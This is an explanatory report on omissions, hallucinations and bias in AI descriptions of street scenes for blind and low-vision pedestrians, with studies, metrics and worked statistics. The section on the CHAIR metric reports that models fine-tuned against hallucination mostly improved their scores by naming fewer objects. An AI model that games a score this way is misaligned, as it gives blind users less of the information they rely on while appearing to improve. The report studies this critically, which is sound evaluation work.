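# Bias and omission in AI descriptions of city streets, and their effects on blind and low-vision people

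## AI descriptions of streets and the people who rely on them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people (those with no sight or with sight loss that glasses do not correct) use these models to learn what is in front of a camera, such as the print on a tin, the layout of a hotel room or the street outside. Some hold up a phone on the sidewalk, and others go through photographs of a route at home before they set out. The description can leave out something the person needs, include something that isn't there, or make a judgement about a place that the photograph doesn't support. A sighted reader can look and correct these errors, but a blind reader often has only a cane or guide dog, hearing and memory to check the description against.

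More than 7 million people in the United States and more than 250 million worldwide are blind or have low vision, according to *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*. Most have some sight. Manduchi and Kurniawan (2011), in *Mobility-Related Accidents Experienced by People with Visual Impairment*, cite an estimate that only about 20 percent of legally blind people (those whose sight falls below a legal threshold) have light perception or less. In *Blindness and visual impairment*, a survey of patients in Turin, 44 percent needed a companion to go out, and only 51 percent used any personal aid.

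### From photograph to sentence

A VLM has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the photograph into a grid of small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers that captures its shapes, colours and textures and how they relate to the rest of the picture. A connecting layer converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces the description one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how probable every candidate is, given the image, the instructions and the text so far, and picks a likely one.

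Small objects therefore provide the model with little information. If the squares are 16 pixels across, a common size, a picture 640 pixels square contains 1,600 of them, and a strip of textured paving on the far side of a road may fill two or three. The language model also relies on patterns from its training. Many crossings have signals, so "with a pedestrian signal" is a probable continuation of a sentence about a crossing, even if the photograph doesn't show one. The basic process doesn't check the finished sentence against the picture, though a developer can add such a check.

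The prompt is the set of instructions sent to the AI model with the picture. In an app, the developer usually writes most of it, and the user never hears it. One example is StreetReaderAI, a Google research prototype that describes street-view photographs. *Making Street View Accessible Using Context-Aware Multimodal AI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025), which calls the prototype StreetViewAI, lists three inputs: the user's current view as an image 640 pixels square, facts from map data (heading, address, nearby places), and an optional profile of the user's sight and mobility needs. The prompt instructs the model to describe the view for blind and low-vision people in two or three sentences, concentrating on eight areas that include spatial relationships and navigation cues.

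The model cannot cover eight areas in three sentences, so its prompt and training together determine what it includes. Google Research describes a second prompt for the same prototype that replaces the emphasis on navigation and safety with a tour guide's emphasis on history and architecture. The same photograph then yields a different description, and a missing curb ramp that belongs in the first may not belong in the second.

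Removing the limit would not solve this. An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, point to the mental load that long, unstructured descriptions impose. Pedestrians would also find it hard to listen to traffic at a junction while hearing eight sentences about it. When Oxley, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Road Safety for Pedestrians' Who Are Blind or Have Low Vision*, asked BLV people in Victoria, Australia, how they cross roads, listening was by far the most common strategy.

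### The tools in use

The simplest tools are apps that describe a single photograph and, in most cases, answer questions about it. Be My Eyes began as a service that connects blind callers with sighted volunteers over video, and later added an automatic describer, Be My AI. Microsoft's Seeing AI is a similar app. An and colleagues report that Be My Eyes uses OpenAI's GPT-4, while Microsoft does not disclose the model behind Seeing AI. Researchers test named models, so Seeing AI users cannot tell which results apply to it. People also use general chatbots to describe photographs. Of the eight blind and low-vision participants An and colleagues recruited in South Korea, six had used Seeing AI and four had used chatbots such as ChatGPT.

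Live camera assistants hold a spoken conversation about a continuous video feed. On October 1, 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of this kind in its voice assistant Gemini Live on Android phones. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that it also gives directions for aiming the camera, such as panning right or stepping back, which helps people who cannot see the screen frame the shot. Google developed it with Aira, a company that provides visual interpreting for blind people, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part. The two companies had announced their plan for an AI interpreter at Google's 2025 developer conference, which Danielsen (2025) covered in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* for the National Federation of the Blind's magazine.

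Google's examples for Guided Vision are food labels, menus in dim restaurants and household objects. In a footnote to its September preview, *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026), the company warns users, "Don't use it for navigation or obstacle detection." The warning is sensible, but the camera works just as readily on a street corner, and a person at an unfamiliar crossing still has the same reasons to want a description.

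Smart glasses, such as Meta's Ray-Ban models, have a camera in the frame and a speaker near the ear, which leaves both hands free for a cane or a dog's harness. Other developers are moving the model onto the phone. Envision (2026), a maker of assistive software, announced in June 2026 that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description on the device itself with Google's Gemma 4 model. Such a tool could work without a network connection, but a model that fits on a phone is smaller than the ones in data centres, and good results from one are weak evidence of how well the other performs.

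Street-view tools help people plan trips. StreetReaderAI and SceneScout, both research prototypes, describe stored street photographs so that a user can examine a bus stop or a building entrance from home. Since the photographs may be years old, these tools are better suited to describing permanent features than temporary obstacles such as parked scooters. When planning a trip, a user who relies on an incorrect description may choose the wrong route or give up a trip that was possible.

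### What a blind pedestrian needs from a street

An accessibility feature is a part of a street that affects whether a disabled person can use the street. For blind pedestrians, the important features are those that affect how well they can find where the sidewalk ends, face the right way, choose when to cross, and keep a straight line to the other side.

Tactile paving, a textured ground surface that a person can feel underfoot or with a cane, helps with the first two by marking a route or an edge. Raised domes commonly warn of a road or a platform edge, and raised bars show a direction to follow, though the patterns vary between countries. An audible signal helps with timing by sounding when pedestrians have their turn. Many models also tick quietly the rest of the time so that a person can find the pole and its button. Without an audible signal, a blind pedestrian has to work out the lights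 from the movement of traffic, and quiet vehicles make that harder. In Oxley and colleagues' survey, a third of the people who walked unassisted were "not at all confident" around cyclists, and a third felt the same around electric vehicles.

Crossing geometry means the width of the road, the number of lanes, the angle of the crossing, any island in the middle and the shape of the corner. Sighted people take this in at a glance. A blind pedestrian may line up using the curb or the sound of cars travelling parallel to the intended path. At a broad, rounded corner, stepping straight off the curb can lead towards the middle of the junction. Painted stripes cannot be felt with a cane, although someone with a little sight may rely on them.

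A cane sweeping the ground finds bins, bollards and parked scooters, usually in time, but it passes under a low branch, a sign or the back of a truck. So "there is a tree on the left" is a poor description if one of the tree's branches crosses the sidewalk at face height.

Disabled people differ in what they need from a street. A curb ramp slopes the sidewalk down to the level of the road, and a wheelchair user may have no way across without it. But the ramp also removes the edge that cane users rely on to find where the road begins. Tactile paving at the foot of the ramp can restore that warning, so a description that mentions the ramp but not whether there is tactile paving is only half useful to a blind reader. Calling the corner "accessible" is worse, because the reader can't tell for whom. Needs also vary among blind and low-vision people. Oxley and colleagues found that people with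 greater sight loss relied more on hearing, while those with less relied more on their remaining vision, so a strongly coloured curb edge may help only some of them.

### How often accidents happen

Two surveys have asked blind and low-vision people about accidents, and both are well over a decade old. Manduchi and Kurniawan surveyed 307 blind and legally blind adults, nearly all in the United States, between October and December 2009. They reported that 13 percent had head-level accidents (collisions with something at chest height or above) at least once a month, and 7 percent fell while walking at least once a month. Of the head-level accidents, 86 percent happened outdoors. Tree branches caused most of the outdoor accidents, and others involved poles, signs, construction equipment and trucks. Nearly a quarter of the head-level accidents had medical consequences, including stitches and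 broken teeth. Guide-dog users reported head-level accidents about as often as cane users did.

An and colleagues, citing this survey and a later one, give a much larger figure, writing that about 40 percent of legally blind people have accidents or falls at least once a month. The text of the 2011 article gives no such figure. The questionnaire may have added to the confusion. As printed in 2011, its top two answers, "once a month or more frequently" and "more often than once a month", overlap. An earlier version of the article, by Manduchi and Kurniawan, in *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*, words the first of these as "once a month or less frequently". The top answer came from 18 percent of the legally blind respondents and 9 percent of the blind ones, which averages to about 13 percent over the whole sample, so the 13 percent figure refers to people who were hitting their heads more than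 once a month.

That survey left out traffic, which Oxley and colleagues covered in a telephone survey of 607 BLV people in Victoria in October and November 2011. Almost 8 percent had been in a collision with a vehicle or a cyclist within the previous five years, and nearly another 20 percent had come close to one. The near-collisions clustered at intersections, but most of the collisions happened on footpaths.

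All these figures rely on respondents' memories, and neither survey had a comparison group of sighted pedestrians. Manduchi and Kurniawan's respondents were also younger and more experienced travellers than BLV people in general. Both surveys predate VLM apps and rental scooters, so they provide evidence about which hazards hurt people but not about whether a description prevents an injury.

### Three faults at one crossing

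A photograph of a street corner might show a curb ramp with a strip of raised domes, a striped crossing over two empty lanes, some shops on the far side, and a rental scooter lying across the ramp, but no traffic lights. A model might describe it this way: "You are at the corner of a quiet street. A ramp with tactile paving leads down to a marked crossing with a pedestrian signal, and there are shops on the other side."

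The missing scooter is an omission, something visible in the image and relevant to the user that the description leaves out. The pedestrian signal is a hallucination, something the description states that is not in the image. A user who believes the signal exists may wait for a tone that never comes or, more dangerously, assume that a red light is holding back the cars. "Quiet" is an unsupported judgement, an evaluation or inference that the image does not establish. The street may be quiet, but a photograph has no sound and covers only a fraction of a second. Someone who crosses by ear may take the word to mean that it is safe to cross.

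A description can mention an object but omit necessary details about it. An and colleagues give the example "A car is parked on the right side of the street", which omits the car's distance and precise direction. A person about to walk past the car needs both, though a sighted reader would not object to their absence.

Of the three faults, an omission is the hardest for a blind user to notice. Hallucinations are also hard to notice because, as Froehlich and colleagues observe of their own prototype, true and false statements come with equal confidence. But a user who is told of a signal can test the claim by feeling for the pole, listening for the tick, taking a second photograph or asking a passer-by. An experienced user can also learn to distrust the word "quiet". A description that does not mention a scooter, however, reads the same whether the ramp is clear, the encoder failed to detect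 the scooter, or the model detected it but used its three sentences to describe the shops.

Asking a direct question helps only in the last of those cases, and only if the user thinks to ask. At every corner, a user could reasonably ask whether anything is blocking the ramp, whether there are branches, roadworks or missing paving, and how many lanes there are. Few people will ask all of these questions every time while standing beside traffic.

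## Gaps in training data and street imagery

When an AI description leaves out a scooter, the cause may be the model's training data or the photograph it was given. Models learn which words go with which pictures from captions, most of which sighted people wrote for other sighted people. The photograph may be dark, crooked or several years out of date. Most researchers have studied these problems without asking a model to describe a street, so their results apply to street descriptions only indirectly.

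### CLIP and photographs by blind people

The most thorough early test concerned CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that matches images with text but does not write descriptions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, both trained on captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To name an object, CLIP picks the candidate label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Developers have built CLIP into systems that caption images, find objects and generate pictures, so its weaknesses can carry over into tools whose users have never heard of it.

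*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP that differed in size and in training data, which ranged from 80 million to 3.8 billion captioned images. Each version did the same object-naming task on two collections of images taken by BLV people and two standard collections from the web. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on the BLV images. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

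The team then tested the possible causes separately, starting with the content of the pictures. They used ORBIT, a set of videos that 67 BLV people filmed of their own belongings, and gave CLIP twenty labels to choose from each time. When an object appeared alone, CLIP correctly named 58.9 percent of ordinary objects, such as keys, but only 41.8 percent of assistive ones, such as guide canes and Braille displays. With other items in view, the figures fell to 50.9 and 25.8 percent. More training data raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap about the same.

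Caption counts suggest why. Massiceti and colleagues searched three of the large caption collections used to train these models for the names of the ORBIT objects. After adjusting for the number of synonyms searched, they found the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than the ordinary ones. The largest collection, LAION-2B, mentioned the assistive objects about 71,000 times in 2.3 billion captions. It had seven times as many noun phrases as the smaller LAION-400M but less than four times as many different ones, so the larger crawl mostly added repeated phrases. These counts miss objects that are pictured but not named in the caption, such as a white cane in a photograph captioned "Sunday in the park".

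CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when a label gave an object's colour than when it gave its material, and the captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials. BLV people often describe things by touch, so a search for "bumpy paving" might work less well than one for "yellow paving", although the study did not test this on streets.

Five example pictures of each object raised accuracy on objects filmed alone to 86.2 percent for assistive objects and 88.3 percent for ordinary ones. The method averages the image encoder's numbers for the five examples and matches each new picture to the nearest average, without using any words. The encoder must therefore have already captured much of what distinguishes a guide cane from other things, and a good part of what it lacked was the link to the name. The examples helped less in videos with other items in view, which are far more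 like a street corner. Accuracy there was 54.5 percent for assistive objects and 69.1 percent for ordinary ones, and even 40 examples left a gap of 14 to 15 points.

CLIP is now an old model, but the gap persists in newer ones. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) reports results on ORBIT videos for seven newer open models, including Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V-2.6. The models scored between 52 and 70 percent on general objects and between 21 and 44 percent on assistive ones. These figures are not directly comparable with CLIP's, because the newer models had to produce the object's name themselves. The test did not include the large commercial models of the time.

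The assistive objects in both studies are things people own, such as Braille displays, rather than street features such as curb ramps. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to streets. The researchers watched 21 online videos of BLV people travelling, listed the objects that affected each person's path, and revised the list with six people, four of them blind or with low vision. Most of the 90 objects on the final list have no label in the standard labelled image collections. Nine of the 90, including overhanging branches, pose the greatest risk because a cane tends to miss them or because they don't belong on a sidewalk. Only three of those nine had a label in any of the collections.

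An older detector cannot name an object that is missing from its list of labels. A missing label matters less for a vision-language model (VLM), which learns from free text that may include "overhanging branch". Islam and colleagues also tested BLIP, an early VLM, by asking about each of the 90 objects in turn. BLIP confirmed 83 percent of the objects that were present, but about two-thirds of its "yes" answers were wrong.

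### What caption writers leave out

Islam and colleagues suspect that the labels are missing because most annotators are sighted crowd workers with little understanding of disability. They did not test this, but a later study examined caption writers' habits directly.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use the term "reporting bias" for people's tendency to leave visible details out of captions. Someone posting a picture of a match writes "at the game today!" and does not say how many people are in the crowd or where they are standing. The explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to give listeners as much information as they need and no more. A caption writer who doesn't know the reader has to guess what they need, and leaves out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. The texture of the sidewalk outside a café probably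 seems both obvious and irrelevant to most sighted writers.

The team searched training captions for words about position, number, absence and the order of events, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of LAION-2B's captions actually describe where one thing is in relation to another, and another 0.1 percent describe what is missing or not the case. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent. Descriptions of position and absence both matter at a crossing, where a blind pedestrian needs to know that the pole is to the left of the ramp, or that there is no signal.

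Caption writers can supply this information if asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard caption collection, 8 captions gave a position and 2 contained a negation. When the instructions asked for both, 14 gave a position and 52 contained a negation. Asking for one kind of information did little to increase the others, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. People who want captions to include curb ramps will probably have to ask for them specifically. Having an AI model write the captions doesn't solve the problem, since the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, was partly machine-written and had similar gaps.

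Some of the gaps have narrowed in newer models. On pictures showing only two household objects, GPT-4o chose the right spatial caption 91.5 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 98.5 percent. Negation remained hard. When the task was to pick the caption that correctly stated what an object was *not*, GPT-4o scored 22.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing, and OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7 percent. In a test closer to the case of the missing signal, Karamolegkou and colleagues asked seven models about items that did not appear in the video. Their answers noted the absence only 8 to 18 percent of the time. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video did not provide the answer.

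It is harder to say how much of an omission on a real street comes from captions. The 100-photograph test shows that instructions change what people write. There is also some direct evidence that changing the training data changes how a model performs. Kamath and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 extra training on examples rich in counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7. The effect can be much larger. Llama 3.2 scored under 10 out of 100 on Braille transcription when Karamolegkou and colleagues first tested it, and about 85 after training on Braille examples.

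None of these researchers added captions about tactile paving and then checked whether street descriptions began to mention it. For accessibility features, the caption explanation is a reasonable inference from other subjects, but other explanations are possible. The paving may fill too few squares of the image for the encoder to register it, or the prompt may leave no room to mention it. The large commercial developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count the captions behind the models in the most popular apps.

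### Blurred, tilted and badly framed photographs

Blind people cannot visually check the photographs they take. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) sorts the resulting flaws into blur, too much light, too little light, obstruction (often a finger over the lens), bad framing and rotation. Blur may be less common than expected. In the diary study *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), 92 percent of 316 photographs were clear, but 64 percent were poorly lit and only 52 percent showed the whole subject without obstruction.

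Bad lighting was also among the flaws that most reduced CLIP's accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues estimated the effect of each flaw with the others held constant. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people had sent to a question-answering app. Obstruction lowered it by 9 and 14 points, respectively. The losses add up when a picture has several flaws.

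In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer VLMs and 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged products. At least three of five sighted crowd workers had been able to caption each photograph. The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without serious mistakes. The table shows the percentage of captions that failed this test.

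| Model | No flaw | Blur only | Bad framing only | Rotation only | All three | Any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 36 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 14 | 50 | 44 | 29 | 73 | 56 |
| Molmo 72B | 13 | 48 | 50 | 65 | 84 | 64 |

The failures include omissions and hallucinations. Llama recognised a blurred box of sweets but left out half the brand name. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of such tools, and the error users reported most often was an accurate caption that lacked critical information.

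Results from pictures of packaged goods apply only partly to streets. Blur destroys fine detail in any picture, and a badly aimed phone can cut off a signal pole as easily as a brand name, so some loss of accuracy outdoors is very likely, but it could be larger or smaller than the loss for packages. A package is close to the camera and has its name printed in large letters, and most of those in the study were American brands that will appear often in a model's training data. A street has dozens of things worth mentioning at different distances, and there is no agreed list for judging whether a description is complete. The study also had too few dark or overexposed pictures to analyse lighting, which was the most common flaw in the diary study and is an obvious problem on a street at night. None of these problems applies to street-view tools, which use pictures taken from a car, but those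 tools have other drawbacks, including a viewpoint that blind participants have complained about.

### Richer and poorer places

Models have had trouble with photographs of poor homes as well. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested several image-recognition systems on nearly a million pictures of homes, with no people in them. One set came from Dollar Street, a website that documents how families around the world live. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, correctly named the kind of room in 91 percent of pictures from the most developed countries and 43 percent from the least developed. It gave vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" 37 percent of the time for the least developed countries, compared with 5 percent for the most developed. Such answers are true but leave out details a blind reader would want.

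Older classifiers included a label such as "slum", "jail cell" or "junkyard" among their five best guesses for 27 percent of the Dollar Street pictures, and they did so more often when the family's income was lower. GPT-4V gave labels of this kind to 3 percent of pictures from the least developed countries and to none from the most developed. It gave none to Airbnb pictures, where hosts show their homes at their best, and its accuracy on them hardly varied between countries. Within the United States, however, its accuracy was 80 percent in poorer counties and 91 percent in richer ones.

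Greene and colleagues conclude that training sets need more pictures from poorer places, but their evidence is a correlation between wealth and accuracy. The pictures also show homes, so the study does not establish whether models describe whole cities differently.

*Street View for Whom?* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that suburban and wealthier areas tended to have older Google Street View images in three of the four American cities it studied. Dense areas where many people walk to work tended to have newer images, as did areas with more non-white residents. The study collected the date of the newest image at points across Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle, averaged the images' ages within small census areas, and compared them with census data. Detroit was the exception. Its correlations were weak, and its denser areas tended to have older images.

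The correlations are modest everywhere. The strongest one that Wang and colleagues cite for Seattle, between home values and image age, is 0.34, which accounts for about 12 percent of the variation between areas. They call the pattern "digital redlining", but the term fits poorly because the original redlining denied loans to poor and Black neighbourhoods, while here the expensive suburbs have the older images. They also cite an earlier analysis of five American cities in which disadvantaged areas had the longer delays, and contrasting results from Latin America, so the direction may not hold elsewhere. They measured only the age of the newest image, so they could not identify streets with no images at all.

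A better model cannot fix the problem that old images create for a blind person planning a route. A description may match the photograph in every detail and still omit a signal the city installed last year, or include a ramp that roadworks have since removed. Google supplies a capture date with its images, so a street-view tool could at least read the date aloud.

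## How omissions and biases are measured

Gaps in training data and outdated photographs are reasons to expect omissions, but finding out how common they are requires counting them. Omissions are harder to count than hallucinations because they leave nothing in the text to compare with the photograph. To find them, a checker needs a separate list of what the photograph shows and has to decide which items matter to the user. Most automatic scores for image descriptions use no such list, or take it from captions by sighted writers.

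### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned CLIP into a way of grading captions. The score compares CLIP's list of numbers for the photograph with its list for the caption, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1.

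CLIPScore is good at detecting captions that name the wrong thing. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87 percent of the time. When Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) shuffled descriptions among pictures in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43. But for descriptions paired with the right picture, the score had no significant correlation with the ratings given by sighted people or by blind and low-vision people.

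A small street feature has little influence on the score. The standard version of CLIPScore shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels square and divides it into a seven-by-seven grid. A strip of paving that filled two or three 16-pixel squares of a 640-pixel photograph would then cover less than a tenth of one grid square. Kreiss and colleagues point out that CLIP also crops pictures to the centre and cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). The score may therefore leave out a curb ramp at the edge of the photograph and the last sentence of a long description.

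Very short captions get higher CLIPScores when they name more of what is in the picture. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) compared sentences that only named one, two or three objects in a picture, and the sentences with three objects scored significantly higher than those with two. This is weak evidence that a 60-word street description would score lower if it left out one ramp. In Kreiss and colleagues' collection, where descriptions averaged about 25 words, longer descriptions did not score higher.

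### CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised CHAIR to detect captions that name things the picture doesn't show. It has two versions, one that counts objects and one that counts sentences, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRi = mentioned objects that are absent from the image ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences that mention an absent object ÷ all sentences

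One example is a photograph of a woman on the phone. A caption that describes her as sitting on a bench mentions three objects, but there is no bench, so its CHAIRi (the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image) is 0.33. A caption that mentions only the woman and the phone gets 0, the best possible score.

Neither formula includes the objects that a caption leaves out, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects. Suppose a street photograph shows 12 objects and a description names 10, two of which aren't there. The description has a CHAIRi of 0.20 and covers eight of the 12 objects. A shorter description that names four objects correctly has a CHAIRi of 0 but covers only a third of the objects.

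Rohrbach and colleagues focused on hallucination, citing research in which some visually impaired people preferred correctness to coverage, but they also called for other measures that would include missed objects. Their measure checks only the 80 kinds of object labelled in the COCO collection, which include traffic lights and fire hydrants but not curb ramps or tactile paving. A description could therefore invent a curb ramp without affecting the score.

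*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much of the progress on CHAIR comes from mentioning fewer objects. It compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, with four public versions that developers had trained further to reduce hallucination. CHAIRi fell from 14.4 percent in the original to between 3.4 and 12.1 percent in the other versions. The captions also named a smaller share of the objects present, down from 80.5 percent to between 65.1 and 76.2 percent.

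Lee then raised the probability of the marker that ends a caption, so that the original model stopped writing earlier and named the same share of the objects as each retrained version. For three of the four versions, this reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the CHAIRi improvement without retraining. The remaining 1.3 to 5 percentage points were a real reduction in hallucination at equal coverage. The fourth version had no measurable advantage over the original model at equal coverage.

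Making the three retrained versions write longer captions recovered only 2 to 9 percent of the lost coverage, and about 95 percent of the added mentions repeated objects already named. Length is therefore a poor guide to coverage. One retrained version wrote slightly longer captions than the original, 93 words against 90, but named 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. These results come from versions of one model released in 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in the commercial models behind today's apps. Still, a low hallucination rate reported without a measure of coverage isn't enough to show that a describer has improved.

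### Comparison with reference captions

Several older metrics score a model's description by comparing it with captions that people wrote for the same picture. BLEU and METEOR match words and phrases, CIDEr gives more credit for matching rarer phrases, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in the two texts. If none of the human captions mentions tactile paving, a description isn't penalized for omitting it and may even score lower for including it, because the extra words match nothing.

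Such shared omissions are likely, because people and models tend to leave out the same kinds of things. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared COCO's captions with its object labels. Captions mentioned the most frequently missed kind of object only about half as often as it appeared in the pictures, and for many kinds, most of the missed objects were small or medium-sized. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that VLM captions omit smaller objects more often.

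Some researchers pair CHAIR with a measure of coverage. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), for example, also counts how many of the objects in the reference captions appear in the generated caption. This would expose a model that improves its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, but it doesn't detect the omission of an object that is also missing from the references.

*Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024), a study of photographs by blind people, showed how much the choice of reference captions matters. The researchers asked 165 people to search the VizWiz collection for pictures related to their own cultures and write better captions for them. This produced a set of 324 images from 60 cultures, each with two new captions. Six models then described the images, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt asking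 for cultural information.

With the ordinary prompt, InstructBLIP, a small open model, had a CIDEr score of 77.1 against the original VizWiz captions, and GPT-4o had 66.8. Against the new captions, the same descriptions scored 60.0 for InstructBLIP and 99.8 for GPT-4o. Human raters who could see the pictures agreed with the second ranking. They judged GPT-4o's captions accurate more than 90 percent of the time, and those of the two BLIP-family models inaccurate more than half the time.

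The automatic scores also mostly favoured the ordinary prompt, even when the references contained cultural details. GPT-4o's CIDEr score against the new captions fell from 99.8 to 72.8 with the cultural prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 88.8 to 34.1. The raters, however, preferred the culturally prompted captions for four of the six models. Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that the cultural prompt produced longer captions, which the scores penalise.

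The study doesn't establish which captions blind people would choose, because four out of six is a narrow majority and the raters were imagining a visually impaired friend. All six models are now old, but the warning about scoring still applies because the formulas haven't changed.

### Mention rate and recognition rate

The most direct way to measure omissions is to collect photographs that show one accessibility feature and calculate the share of descriptions that mention it, called the mention rate. The researcher then asks the model about each photograph directly, for example "Is there tactile paving in this picture?" The share of photographs for which the model answers yes is the recognition rate.

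If the model recognises everything it mentions, the two rates are connected:

mention rate = recognition rate × share mentioned once recognised

A description can omit a street feature because the model fails to detect it, which is a failure of recognition, or because the model detects it but leaves it out, which is a failure of selection. A better prompt may be enough to correct poor selection, while poor recognition probably requires a sharper picture or a better model. Misra and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2015, when they trained an image classifier to estimate separately whether an object was visible and whether a person would mention it.

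An invented example shows how the formula works. A researcher has 40 photographs from each of two districts, all showing tactile paving.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs showing tactile paving | 40 | 40 |
| Free descriptions that mention it | 16 | 8 |
| Photographs where the model confirms it when asked | 32 | 30 |
| Mention rate | 40% | 20% |
| Recognition rate | 80% | 75% |
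| Share mentioned once recognised | 50% | 26.7% |

The mention rate is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 in the first district and 0.75 × 0.267 = 0.20 in the second. The model recognises the paving almost equally well in both places, so most of the gap comes from selection. Changing only the second district's recognition rate to match the first's would raise its mention rate from 20 to 21.3 percent, while changing only its selection rate to match would raise it to 37.5 percent.

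With so few photographs, the gap itself is uncertain. The standard error of the difference between the two mention rates is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40) = 0.10

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the mention gap runs from about 0.4 to 39.6 percentage points. The true gap could be almost zero or twice what the researcher found. The difference in selection is even less certain, because it is based on only the 32 and 30 photographs in which the model recognised the paving. Its interval runs from just below zero to about 47 points. With 400 photographs per district and the same percentages, the interval for the mention gap would narrow to about 14 to 26 points. Even this interval assumes that the photographs are independent, and ten photographs of one street provide less information than photographs of ten different streets.

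Direct questions can also lead a model to report features that aren't there. Suppose the researcher also asks about 60 photographs from the first district that show no tactile paving, and the model wrongly answers yes for 12 of them. It has now answered yes 44 times, 32 of them correctly, so its precision is 32/44, or 73 percent. For a blind user who asks the question at every corner, about one in four "yes" answers would be wrong.

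Precision also depends on how common the feature is. If only ten of 100 photographs showed paving, a model with the same rates of correct and false confirmation would confirm paving correctly eight times and wrongly 18 times, for a precision of 31 percent. A recognition rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model that always answered yes would have a perfect recognition rate. BLIP showed some tendency towards this in Islam and colleagues' test.

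The formula can also assign an omission to the wrong cause. A direct question names the feature, which may help the model find something it would not have detected while writing a general description. The formula would then count a failure of detection as a failure of selection. A model may also mention paving in its description but answer no when asked about it. If this happened in three of the 16 descriptions from the first district, the share mentioned once recognised would be 13 out of 32, or 41 percent, instead of 50 percent. Researchers can check for such inconsistencies by comparing the description with the answer for each photograph.

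### Changing the prompt or the place

To test whether the wording of a request biases a description, a researcher can keep the photograph the same and change the prompt. Any consistent difference between the descriptions must then come from the prompt. One version might be a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a given group or a resident of a given place. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) used this design to compare neutral requests with requests that mention a disability.

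Many models give different descriptions when they receive the same prompt twice, so researchers need repeated runs of each prompt to distinguish this variation from an effect of the persona. A prompt may also make descriptions longer, which tends to raise the mention rate for many features at once. If the model omits a curb ramp under both prompts, the comparison finds no difference, so it can't establish that either description is adequate.

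To measure differences between places, the researcher uses the same prompt to compare descriptions of photographs from different districts or cities. The photographs need to match in anything else that could affect the description, such as the light, the camera, the distance to the feature and how much of the frame it fills. In the invented example, the second district might have busier streets, so a model limited to three sentences could have no room to mention the paving, regardless of what it had learned about the district.

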